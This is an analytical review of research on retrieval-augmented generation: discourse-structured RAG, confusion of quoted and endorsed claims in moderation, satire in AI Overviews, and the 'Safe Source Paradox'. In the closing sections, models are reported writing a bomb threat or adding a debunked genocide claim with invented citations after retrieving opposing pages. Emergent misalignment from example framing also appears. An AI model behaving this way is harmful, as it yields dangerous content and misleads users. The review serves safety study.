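| Standard RAG with a plan written before retrieval | 51.38 | 0.18 |
| Disco-RAG without trees | 56.22 | 0.20 |
| Disco-RAG without the graph | 57.10 | 0.21 |
| Disco-RAG without the plan | 59.75 | 0.22 |
| Disco-RAG | 62.07 | 0.24 |

Planning explains little of the gain. A generic plan added at most 2.05 points to standard RAG, while the trees and graph added 10.42 without a plan. The advantage also grew with the length of the material, from 8.22 points in the shortest group to 19.01 in the longest.

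The result for discourse markers is harder to interpret. In that version, the model linked pairs of chunks with one of 13 words or phrases, such as "however" or "because", and the generator received no trees or discourse plan. The list left out "if", "unless", "until" and "except", so the test shows little about the markers that most often introduce a condition. The test also covered only the markers linking chunks, not those inside them.

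The comparison also does not show that rhetorical relations are the best kind of structure. StructRAG, an earlier system that reorganizes retrieved text into forms such as tables, graphs and catalogues, averaged 60.38 on the same benchmark, only 1.69 points below Disco-RAG. Much of the benefit may come from organizing scattered facts in any sensible way.

The prompts differed too. Liu and colleagues told the standard system to use the retrieved chunks as its only source of factual claims and to omit any claim the chunks did not support. Disco-RAG's prompt required a faithful answer but did not state this rule. The stricter prompt could produce shorter, less complete answers and lower the standard system's score. If the versions with one component removed kept Disco-RAG's prompt, they give a fairer estimate of what each component contributes.

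Disco-RAG also looks less resistant to irrelevant text than its creators suggest. As they replaced more of the ten retrieved chunks with unrelated ones, standard RAG's score fell from 49.33 to 45.23 and Disco-RAG's from 62.07 to 56.17. Disco-RAG still scored much higher, but it lost more points (5.90 against 4.10) and a slightly larger share of its score.

The gains extend to two other benchmarks. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, exact match rose from 38.2 to 42.0. The score for covering the possible answers rose from 24.1 to 32.8, although an earlier system, Tree of Clarifications, had reached 36.6. On SciNews, where systems summarize scientific articles for general readers, the score on SummaC, an automatic estimate of whether the source supports the summary, rose from 60.39 to 69.48. SummaC could detect an overstated finding, but not an omitted warning.

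One of the published examples suggests that some of the improvement has little to do with qualifiers. When asked where Italy won the 2006 World Cup, the standard system answered Munich, although a retrieved chunk placed the final at the Olympiastadion in Berlin. Disco-RAG answered correctly. The answer didn't depend on a condition or rebuttal, so Disco-RAG may have just made better use of a plainly stated fact.

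### Human ratings of faithfulness

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring lost context in a small human evaluation on SciNews. Three graduate students with computer science backgrounds read 15 articles, each with four anonymous summaries in random order, and rated every summary from 1 to 3.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Relevance | Simplicity | Conciseness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model given the full article | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
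| Standard RAG | 1.67 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 1.60 |
| Disco-RAG | 2.53 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.27 |
| Written by people | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.63 | 2.48 |

Disco-RAG closed about 71% of the faithfulness gap between standard RAG and the human-written summaries. According to the raters' instructions, a faithful summary must not overgeneralize findings or "omit critical qualifications that change the meaning of the original text". The ratings, which are the paper's most relevant result, are therefore some evidence that discourse structure preserves qualifiers.

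However, raters also had to lower the faithfulness score for invented or contradictory claims. The published averages do not separate these errors from missing qualifications, so Disco-RAG's higher rating could be mostly due to fewer invented claims. The raters agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), but they were not specialists in the articles' subjects. A misleading summary of a scientific finding is also less serious than an instruction that could injure someone.

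### When the structure is wrong

Liu and colleagues tested how much the system depended on correct structure by damaging one component at a time. They say only that they damaged "some" or "a portion" of the labels, roles or steps. The last column compares each score with the score when they removed that component entirely.

| Component | Change | Score | Compared with removal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
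| Trees | Shuffled some relation labels | 55.48 | −0.74 |
| Trees | Altered some nucleus and satellite roles | 55.15 | −1.07 |
| Trees | Removed a connection to a subtree | 56.77 | +0.55 |
| Graph | Replaced some relation labels | 55.50 | −1.60 |
| Graph | Reversed some directions | 55.82 | −1.28 |
| Graph | Removed some connections | 57.60 | +0.50 |
| Plan | Shuffled some steps | 57.50 | −2.25 |
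| Plan | Removed some steps | 58.14 | −1.61 |

The system scored lower with each of the five changes that introduced false information than with the whole component removed. With two of the three changes that only left information out, it scored slightly higher than with the component removed. This suggests that a wrong relation is worse than a missing one. One possible reason is that the model writes the plan from the trees and graph, so if Liu and colleagues generated new plans after making the changes, each error could have reached the generator both directly and through the plan.

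They emphasize instead that every damaged version still beat standard RAG's 49.33, but each of those versions kept the other two components and the original text. The system scored 56.22 with no trees at all, so its 55.15 with damaged trees doesn't show that those trees were still useful.

The tests help rule out repetition as an explanation for the gains. The trees repeat the text of each chunk unit by unit, so the generator receives the evidence twice. But trees with shuffled labels repeat the same text, and they did no better than no trees.

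The differences are small, though, and Liu and colleagues ran each setting only once. If we assume that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 35 points, the average over 1,600 questions has a standard error of about 0.9. Comparing systems on the same questions would reduce this uncertainty, but the reported significance tests compare Disco-RAG only with standard RAG. Some of the overall scores also don't match the group scores. The four length groups average 59.20 for the version without a plan, but the reported overall score is 59.75. For the version without trees, they average 56.60, but the reported score is 56.22. Weighting the groups by their number of questions doesn't reproduce the reported scores either. The safest conclusion is that partly wrong structure did no better than no structure.

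Random damage may also exaggerate the effect of a real parser's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to produce the trees, graph and plan, and kept the 70B model for the answers, the score fell by only 1.55 points, to 60.52. The smaller model presumably made more mistakes, but many may have harmlessly confused similar relations, whereas random shuffling can turn a condition into evidence.

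But, as with parser scores, an average can hide the rare mistake that reverses advice. Suppose an old leaflet gives a child's dose as 10 ml, and a later notice corrects it to 5 ml. The graph should have a link labelled Replaces from the notice to the leaflet. If the model reverses that link, the graph shows the leaflet replacing the notice. Both texts are still in the prompt, so the generator might detect the contradiction, but if it follows the graph, it will recommend twice the correct dose. On Loong, a reversal like this would make at most one of 1,600 answers wrong.

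Whether structure reduces harm therefore depends on how often the relevant relation is right and how much the generator relies on it. Let *a* be the probability that the generator loses or reverses a qualifier when it receives plain text, *b* the probability when it also receives the correct relation, and *w* the probability when it receives a wrong one. If the parser is right with probability *p*, adding structure helps when

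```
p × b + (1 − p) × w < a,   or   p > (w − a) / (w − b)
```

This assumes that *w* > *a* > *b*. With invented values of 10% for *a*, 2% for *b* and 30% for *w*, the parser has to be right more than 71% of the time. If the generator relies less on the labels, so that *b* is 6% and *w* is 15%, the threshold falls to 56%, but a correct label then prevents fewer errors. Nobody has measured these three probabilities for a RAG system with discourse structure. The formula counts every failure equally, so a developer would need a higher threshold if wrong labels tend to cause more serious errors than missing labels do.

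In the corruption tests, removing some of the graph's connections gave a score of 57.60, compared with 55.50 for replacing some of its labels. This suggests a cautious design in which the system omits a relation when the parser's confidence in it is low. The design would need the parser's confidence to reliably indicate its accuracy, and an omitted condition can still be dangerous. But the generator would at least receive the original sentence without a false label.

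### Cost and conditions of use

Disco-RAG makes two extra calls to a language model for every question. Liu and colleagues report that with ten chunks, total token use rose from 3,600 to 7,900 and response time from 7.6 to 9.8 seconds. They say Disco-RAG uses about 2.2 times as many tokens as standard RAG, whatever the number of chunks.

The token figures are probably too low. Fifty chunks of 256 tokens contain 12,800 tokens, and the published prompts include the chunks in all three calls, which makes 38,400 tokens. The reported total for fifty chunks is only 29,600, and it should also cover the trees, the plan and a graph with 2,450 labeled pairs. Reusing stored computation could reduce the computation needed to process the repeated text, but not the number of tokens in the prompts.

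These figures don't include the initial parsing of the collection. A hospital could parse its own leaflets once and reuse the trees for every question. An agent that opens new web pages would have to parse each page before using it, or do without the trees.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only three benchmarks and one retriever, that the model grading Loong may be biased, and that the results may not carry over to other genres or languages. They also warn against using the system in high-stakes settings without additional safeguards and human oversight. The three language models they tested all date from 2024. Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.21 when given the full text of Loong's longest group, below standard RAG's 35.61. Newer models handle long documents better, so added structure could help them much less.

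### No direct test of harm

As of December 2026, searches of recent preprints find no experiment that gives a generator parsed discourse structure and then scores how harmful its answers are. They also find no independent replication of Disco-RAG, with either its original models or current ones. Sediqin and Argamon cite Disco-RAG but test only parsing. Chernyavskiy and colleagues report gains for DiscoRAG, but that is a different system. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) scores harm when agents retrieve web pages, but its experiments vary how and when the agents receive the pages, not whether they receive discourse relations.

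In the closest experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 2026) kept a set of harmful statements fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, in which a few bad examples on one subject lead a model to give harmful or hostile answers on others. In one test, they showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked it 64 questions, many of them on unrelated subjects.

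| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| The assistant's own earlier answers, as examples | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

Telling a model what a piece of text is for can therefore greatly change its behavior. But each label covered a whole block of text, and the researchers wrote the labels themselves, so the experiment did not test a parser. It also can't show that a "negative example" label improves on ordinary retrieval, because plain documents already produced no misaligned answers.

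A second experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues was closer to ordinary RAG. They built collections that were half harmful advice and half safe advice on the same subjects, and gave Gemini the eight best matches for each question. Harmful documents made up 26% of the retrieved items on finance and 46% of those on extreme sports. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of finance answers and 2.6% of extreme sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt instructed Gemini to continue the documents' pattern, those rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

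With the evidence framing, even perfect discourse labels could have prevented only a few failures. But Gemini had safe documents to draw on, and much of the harmful advice was openly reckless. A sentence such as "Take the tablet" looks reasonable when its condition is missing, so a model has less reason to reject it. The effects of framing also varied by model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no more misaligned answers when given the advice as examples than when given it as documents.

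Models can also use some safety information without added structure. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on which diseases a drug treats and which make it unsafe to take. Adding a passage that named the disease in question raised accuracy by 11.1 points on uses and 14.2 points on contraindications, so the models had no special difficulty reading safety facts. When the passage named only the wider family of diseases, the models often chose a related disease instead. If a warning names the danger explicitly, finding the passage may matter more than labeling it. Labels can help more when the warning depends on a link between separate pieces of text, as on the seizure page.

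Some separate evidence suggests that models use relation labels. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) describes a system that uses discourse relations to generate extra training documents. Removing the labels from the generator's input lowered results on all three datasets tested. However, the experiment measured how well the extra documents worked as training data, not whether warnings survived.

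A direct test of harm would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect passages in which people have marked the qualifiers by hand, and give them to a current model in four forms: plain text, text with correct discourse relations, text with a parser's relations, and text with deliberately wrong relations. Judges would record whether each answer kept the qualifier and, if not, how much harm the omission could cause. The results would provide the missing values of *a*, *b* and *w*, and show the net effect of a real parser. If the model lost the qualifier in 10% of answers from plain text and 5% of answers from text with structure, a test using a separate set of about 430 questions for each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

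## Telling a quoted or refuted claim from an endorsed one

A discourse tree records many relations, but a system could avoid some harmful answers if it were given only whether the writer endorses each claim. Philosophers draw a related distinction between *use* and *mention*. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word itself. For retrieval, the distinction has to cover whole claims. A writer uses a claim by asserting it or giving it as advice, and mentions it by quoting or describing it.

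A fact-check has to mention the myth it refutes, as in "The claim that garlic cures flu is false." News reports mention what other people assert. *Counterspeech*, speech that opposes hateful or false posts, often repeats their words to reject them.

A system that confuses use with mention can repeat a quoted myth as fact, or a safety filter can block the text that refutes the myth. In RAG, the second error can lead to the first. If a filter removes the fact-check from the collection, the retriever may find only pages that assert the myth.

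### The 2024 experiments

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested the filtering error with 1,826 pairs, each containing a harmful statement and a reply that opposed it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation, much of it about COVID-19 vaccines. In one pair, a post called the vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply repeated the phrase to say that it was inaccurate. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its post averaged 3.4 words.

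The researchers first asked three OpenAI models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language:

| Model | Hate: mention taken for use | Hate: use taken for mention | Misinformation: mention taken for use | Misinformation: use taken for mention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 14.8% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

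GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it misclassified at least a fifth of the replies as uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made that mistake less often, but it misclassified half of the real misinformation as mentions.

The second task was to decide whether a text is hate speech or misinformation, as moderation systems do. A perfect classifier would flag every harmful post and no replies.

| Classifier | Replies to hate flagged | Hate flagged | Replies to misinformation flagged | Misinformation flagged |
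|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxigen HateBERT | 24.4% | 22.2% | – | – |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 63.3% | – | – |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 73.3% | – | – |
| RoBERTa fake news | – | – | 97.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 86.7% | 26.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 77.8% | 22.1% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |

Two of the older classifiers flagged the replies slightly more often than the harmful posts. A developer who cleaned a collection with the fake-news classifier would delete nearly everything on the subject, including almost all the corrections.

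GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognized as mentions. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that errors in telling uses from mentions propagate to the decision to flag. The link could also arise because subtle replies are hard on both tasks. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the replies to hate speech for uses but flagged only 8.9% as hateful, so it often made the right moderation decision despite the wrong label.

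Single words seem to have strongly influenced which replies were flagged. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies that defended Jewish people and 1.2% of those that defended women. Replies that contained "vaccine", "mRNA" or "please" were more likely to be classified as misinformation, while strong words such as "fake" and "lying" made a false alarm less likely. This pattern is bad for medical fact-checks, which tend to use such technical terms and a measured tone.

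Quotation marks didn't help either. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. This result is tentative because the percentages suggest that only about 20 replies had quotation marks, and verbatim quotations also tend to contain harsher language.

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt:

| Help in the prompt | Replies to hate flagged | Hate flagged | Replies to misinformation flagged | Misinformation flagged |
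|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Examples of use and mention | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Definition and instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed 83% of the false alarms on hate speech and 59% of those on misinformation, and GPT-4 still caught almost as many harmful posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarms on misinformation fell by 73%, but its detection of real misinformation also fell by 27%, so the prompt may have partly just made it more lenient. The instruction also included the rule that a mention of harmful language does not make a text harmful. This added a moderation policy to the linguistic distinction, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

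### Later tests of the distinction

These scores are outdated because the models are several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models, but later work covers parts of the problem.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They hand-coded 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged, and counterspeech made up 6 to 9% of each service's errors. That share depends partly on how much counterspeech the data contained, so it isn't the percentage of counterspeech that the services flagged. The audit confirms that words for groups of people, such as "gay", cause many of the false alarms.

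A different surface feature, the use of second-person words, affects newer models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models flagged 22% and 27% of online comments as toxic, compared with 7.6% in the reference labels. Even with the threshold set to flag as many comments as the reference did, every language model tested flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. Counterspeech often addresses another user directly, so it may well be wrongly flagged for the same reason, though the experiment did not test this.

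Definitions in the prompt don't always help. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied reclaimed slurs using 300 posts labeled by members of the targeted communities. Explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The models were mostly from 2024, so age doesn't explain the contrast with GPT-4's improvement. A more likely reason is that a refutation usually contains words of rejection, whereas the meaning of a reclaimed slur can depend on who is speaking.

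Reported claims are harder still, because a system has to work out whose claim it is. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer asserts that the company said this, but not that it is true. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, asked language models to list the events in a text and label how firmly each source believed in them. The best F1 score was 78.9 for the writer's own beliefs and 25.3 for those of quoted sources. The low score exaggerates the confusion, because an answer counted as correct only if the source, event and label all matched. Of the best model's 326 errors on quoted sources, 150 were about which events to include and only 53 were wrong belief labels. The other 123 named the wrong source, often the writer instead of the person quoted, which presents a reported claim as the writer's own.

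### When a quoted myth becomes a stated fact

Searches of recent work turn up no figure for how often current assistants retrieve a fact-checking page and present the myth it debunks as true. In *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, Anna Toniolo (2026) of the Italian fact-checking site Facta warns in general terms that AI Overviews can lend legitimacy to thoroughly refuted conspiracy theories.

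Other tests mainly measure what models believe. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested language models on well-known myths, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and found that the models did better than people. But the training data probably contained many refutations of these myths, so a new rumor with a single refutation would be a harder test. *Phare* (2025) describes a test set that happens to be closer to the retrieval problem. To write its questions, a model read Wikipedia text about pseudoscience and misconceptions and rewrote each false belief as if it were true, even where the text explained why it was false. The researchers did this deliberately, to test whether models would debunk the claims, but it shows how easily a single prompt can remove a refutation.

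A related error occurs when a system shortens a reported claim by dropping the speaker, so that "A neighbor says the clinic closes at noon" becomes "The clinic closes at noon." *FACTWASH* (2026) examined rewrites of this kind in the notes that AI systems store for later use. A language model asked to find misleading notes missed 14 of the 20 real ones that a human had flagged. The model often wrote in its explanations that the note had kept the core fact, overlooking the change in who was making the claim. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5 reduced the misses but did not eliminate them.

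A quotation can also make a myth more convincing. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models object less to false statements credited to a textbook than to those credited to a friend, and their corrections often mix agreement with disagreement. A hospital's authority might similarly make models object less to a myth quoted on its website.

Anyone who measures how often myths get through has to avoid the same confusion. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. Three AI agents planned a trip, and one of them had the wrong destination. When all three could read each other's messages, a language model that served as judge found many more false statements, and Rodrigues had concluded that the error was spreading. But the judge also counted sentences such as "the booking record lists Lisbon,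 but the task says Barcelona". Rodrigues therefore split the rate of wrong values mentioned, *H*<sub>M</sub>, into those the agent asserted, *H*<sub>A</sub>, and those it attributed to someone else, *H*<sub>T</sub>:

```
change in H_M  =  change in H_A  +  change in H_T
    +0.200     =     −0.021      +     +0.220
```

(The numbers don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The small fall in false assertions was not distinguishable from zero, so almost all of the increase came from agents reporting a teammate's error. Three language models produced the new labels, and no human has checked them yet. The agents were also instructed to flag discrepancies, which made such reports more common than they might otherwise have been.

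### Whether labels change the answer

The clearest gain from labels comes from hospital records, where "no chest pain" and "mother had diabetes" mention conditions that the patient does not have. The system in *ClinicalBench* (2026) uses 122 word patterns to label each mention, for example as present, negated, conditional, uncertain or family history. Adding the labels to an otherwise identical retrieval system raised its score by an average of 16.1 percentage points on questions that depend on these differences. Physicians checked a sample of 189 mentions, and 11 of the 20 errors were conditions labeled as uncertain because a word such as "likely" appeared nearby. The labels influenced what the system retrieved, so the higher score does not show that a generator would have used them correctly.

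A label can also make a model too suspicious. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged claims about invented people after reading several identical news reports. When a note explained the reports' origin, Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims. But it accepted true claims at nearly the same rate, so it must have rejected almost all of those too. When the researchers let it answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is a much better response.

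Labels work less well in training than in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on false documents with disclaimers, some of which identified exactly which parts were false. The models recognized the disclaimers when asked directly, yet training still shifted their beliefs toward the false claims. A company that trains a model on its archive of fact-checks may therefore need to do more than label the false claims.

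None of these experiments labeled the myth and the refutation inside a fact-check and compared the answers with and without the labels.

### Rocks and glue

Sometimes the source contains no refutation. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States, Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the feature was advising people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical newspaper The Onion. According to one overview quoted by Fortune (2024), rocks "contain minerals that are important for your body's health". Another recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on.

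Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, attributes the rock advice to a "data void". Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious page discussed it. A geological software company had republished the satirical piece on its website, and the overview linked to it. Google traced the glue advice to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums.

A discourse parser would have made the rock advice look better supported. The word "because" marks the minerals as a reason for eating rocks, so an accurate tree would show a recommendation with a reason attached. An "endorsed or not" classifier would also label the advice as endorsed, since nothing in the text rejects it. The text is safe only for a reader who knows that The Onion publishes jokes or that people can't digest rocks. Satire depends on such knowledge because, as *WISE* (2025) explains, it imitates real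 news and signals its intent through subtle cues such as an absurd scenario.

The name of the website isn't enough either. A geological software company looks like a reasonable source on rocks. A trustworthy publisher may also carry humor, which is the wrong genre for answering a news question. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes a 2025 test of four AI assistants by journalists from 22 public broadcasters. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a humorous Radio France segment and presented its jokes as fact. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers, but that figure covers all kinds of errors and does not show how often assistants mistake satire for news.

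Google said in its post that it had limited satire, humor and user-generated content in overviews, and had become better at detecting nonsensical questions. These measures act on the source, genre and question, and do not require a discourse tree. However, a broad restriction on forums could exclude useful first-hand advice. Because the rock question is now famous, repeating it on a current model would be a weak test of whether the problem is solved. Fiction that is not humorous is harder to spot. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, July 2026) described a feedback loop that involved Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website.

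### Whether one label would be enough

A classifier that labels each claim as endorsed or not would be simpler than a full parser, and people could annotate examples for it more quickly. The table shows how it would handle cases from this and earlier sections, assuming its labels are always correct.

| Passage | Correct label | What the system still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Put something in their mouth", under the heading "Do not" | Not endorsed | Nothing, if the classifier reads the heading |
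| "Some websites claim that honey is safe for newborns." | Not endorsed | Whether the claim is true |
| "Take the tablet if you have no ulcer." | Endorsed | The condition |
| "Loosen the filter cap", before a ban for red-label pumps | Endorsed | The exception |
| A child's dose that a later notice corrects | Endorsed | The correction |
| Satirical advice to eat rocks | Endorsed | The genre |

For myths, quotations and lists of mistakes, the label could prevent many of the harmful answers that a discourse tree would prevent. It helps very little with conditions and exceptions, because the writer endorses the advice, but only for some readers or situations. The classifier also needs the same context as a parser. If chunking has already separated "Do not" from the list, the classifier will probably label all four actions as endorsed.

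Most retrieved passages endorse the claims they contain, so even a classifier with a low error rate can mislabel many of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 retrieved passages mention a claim without endorsing it, and that the classifier makes errors at the rates GPT-4 did on misinformation in 2024. It would treat about 12 of the 50 as endorsed and label about 37 of the 950 endorsed passages as mentions, so only about half of the passages labeled as mentions would be correctly labeled. A current model would probably do better, but a system that deleted everything labeled as a mention could lose a lot of good advice.

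People can also exploit the distinction. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a writer can disguise hateful content as a quotation or a reply.

Deleting a rejected claim can also leave the user without an answer. Someone who asks whether to put a wallet in the mouth of a person having a seizure needs to hear that the wallet could block the airway. The label marks the advice as rejected, but the system needs a link from the advice to its refutation to find the reason.

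## When the warning is retrieved and the answer is still harmful

Discourse methods can restore a warning that a system has lost, but a model may receive the warning and still give a harmful answer. In several experiments, language models gave more harmful answers after reading safe pages than with no page. Some of those pages argued against what the user wanted. The users in these experiments made harmful requests, so the results do not carry over directly to someone who wants first-aid advice. But some of the harmful content seems to have come from the models' own knowledge rather than from the pages.

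### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. For each question, a keyword search supplied five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Most of the other models also became less safe, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed very little.

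The researchers found a harmful answer in only 5.3% of the document sets retrieved from Wikipedia. When the set was safe, Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time, and these cases made up 81.8% of its unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used a document for the opposite of its purpose. For example, it drew on a text about why people deny climate change and how to counter them to write a speech denying it. In other cases, it added details from its own knowledge, although its instructions were to use only the documents.

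An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two models agreed, so they probably missed some harmful ones. A later test suggests they could have missed many, because a newer version of Llama Guard flagged only 39.4% of web pages that another model had rated as supplying exactly what a harmful request asked for.

### Pages that oppose the request

That later test was part of AgentREVEAL, a study that Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy published in May 2026. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, they paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Every model had a standard instruction to avoid harmful content. In the main condition, an agent received a request and a web page's address, fetched the page and answered. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

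GPT-4 had graded the pages for what the researchers call stance, also from 1 to 5. Stance measures how fully a page would satisfy the request if a model gave the page as its answer, so it is not a discourse relation. The lowest grade is for pages that oppose the request, for example with safety warnings or counterarguments.

| Page the agent received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---:|
| None | 1.80 |
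| On another subject | 1.72 |
| Stance 1: opposes the request | 2.25 |
| Stance 2: discusses the subject without supplying what is asked | 2.73 |
| Stance 3: supplies part of it | 2.71 |
| Stance 4: supplies most of it | 2.71 |
| Stance 5: supplies all of it | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the request raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25, an effect the researchers call the *Safe Source Paradox*. This is a 25% increase in the mean score, not in the number of requests that succeeded. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Measured from the lowest possible score, 1, the increase is 56%.

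In one case, a Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one after fetching a safety page on how to respond to such threats. In another, Llama 3.1 refused to add a claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas to an encyclopedia article. It complied when its prompt included a fact-check debunking the claim, and added citations that were not in the fact-check.

The effect varied greatly between models. The intervals in the last column are the published 95% confidence intervals for the change.

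| Model | No page | Opposing page | Change | Interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | +0.70 | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | +0.93 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | +0.97 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | +0.18 | −0.38 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.23 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | +0.40 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
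| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | +0.17 | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | +0.29 | 0.09 to 0.43 |

Four of the eight models are Qwen models, and their average rise was 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four. For each Qwen model, the reported change is above the top of its own interval, which should not happen if both figures describe the same comparison. One possible reason is that only 281 of the 320 requests had an opposing page, so the averages with and without a page may cover different requests. The midpoints of the eight intervals average 0.26, which would make the overall rise about 14% instead of 25%.

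The researchers also tested six closed models, whose scores rose by 0.07 (o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 0.61 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, on which opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. The researchers excluded these requests because the opposing pages discussed copyright enforcement and not the requested work, so they were partly off topic. That is reasonable, but the averages for the open models include copyright requests.

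### Topic activation

According to the researchers, a page's topic activates knowledge the model already has. A page about responding to bomb threats still discusses bomb threats, and the model then fills in details it learned in training. The results for off-topic pages fit this account. Those pages also covered dangerous subjects, such as malware for cash machines, and some gave instructions, but they did not raise the scores, so harmful material alone was not enough.

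More direct evidence comes from tests of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 100 requests each. An opposing page raised the harmfulness score for 26 requests to the 7B model and 28 to the 14B model. In these cases, the pages averaged 2.35 and 1.93 for harmfulness, respectively, while the answers averaged 4.15 and 4.29. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page.

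New wording alone proves little, since a paraphrase also produces new sequences. The researchers therefore compared each model's answers with what it wrote when they disabled its tendency to refuse and gave it no page. The answers shared more vocabulary with this text than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the smaller model and 10 of 11 for the larger one. The samples are small, and two answers by the same model to the same request would probably resemble each other anyway.

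In the strongest test, GPT-4o rewrote the opposing pages, replacing words about the harmful subject with neutral ones but keeping the warnings against the act. The researchers then measured the probability that each model's answer would begin with a word typical of a refusal.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
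| Opposing page with topic words masked | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Masking the topic restored most of the refusals even though the opposing frame stayed in place, which is good evidence that the frame did not weaken them. But the researchers chose requests for which the original page had already made the answer more harmful, so almost any change to the page could have looked like an improvement. They report using 50 such requests per model, although they had found only 26 and 28 in the same pools. Their list of refusal words also includes "I" and "As", which can begin a harmful answer.

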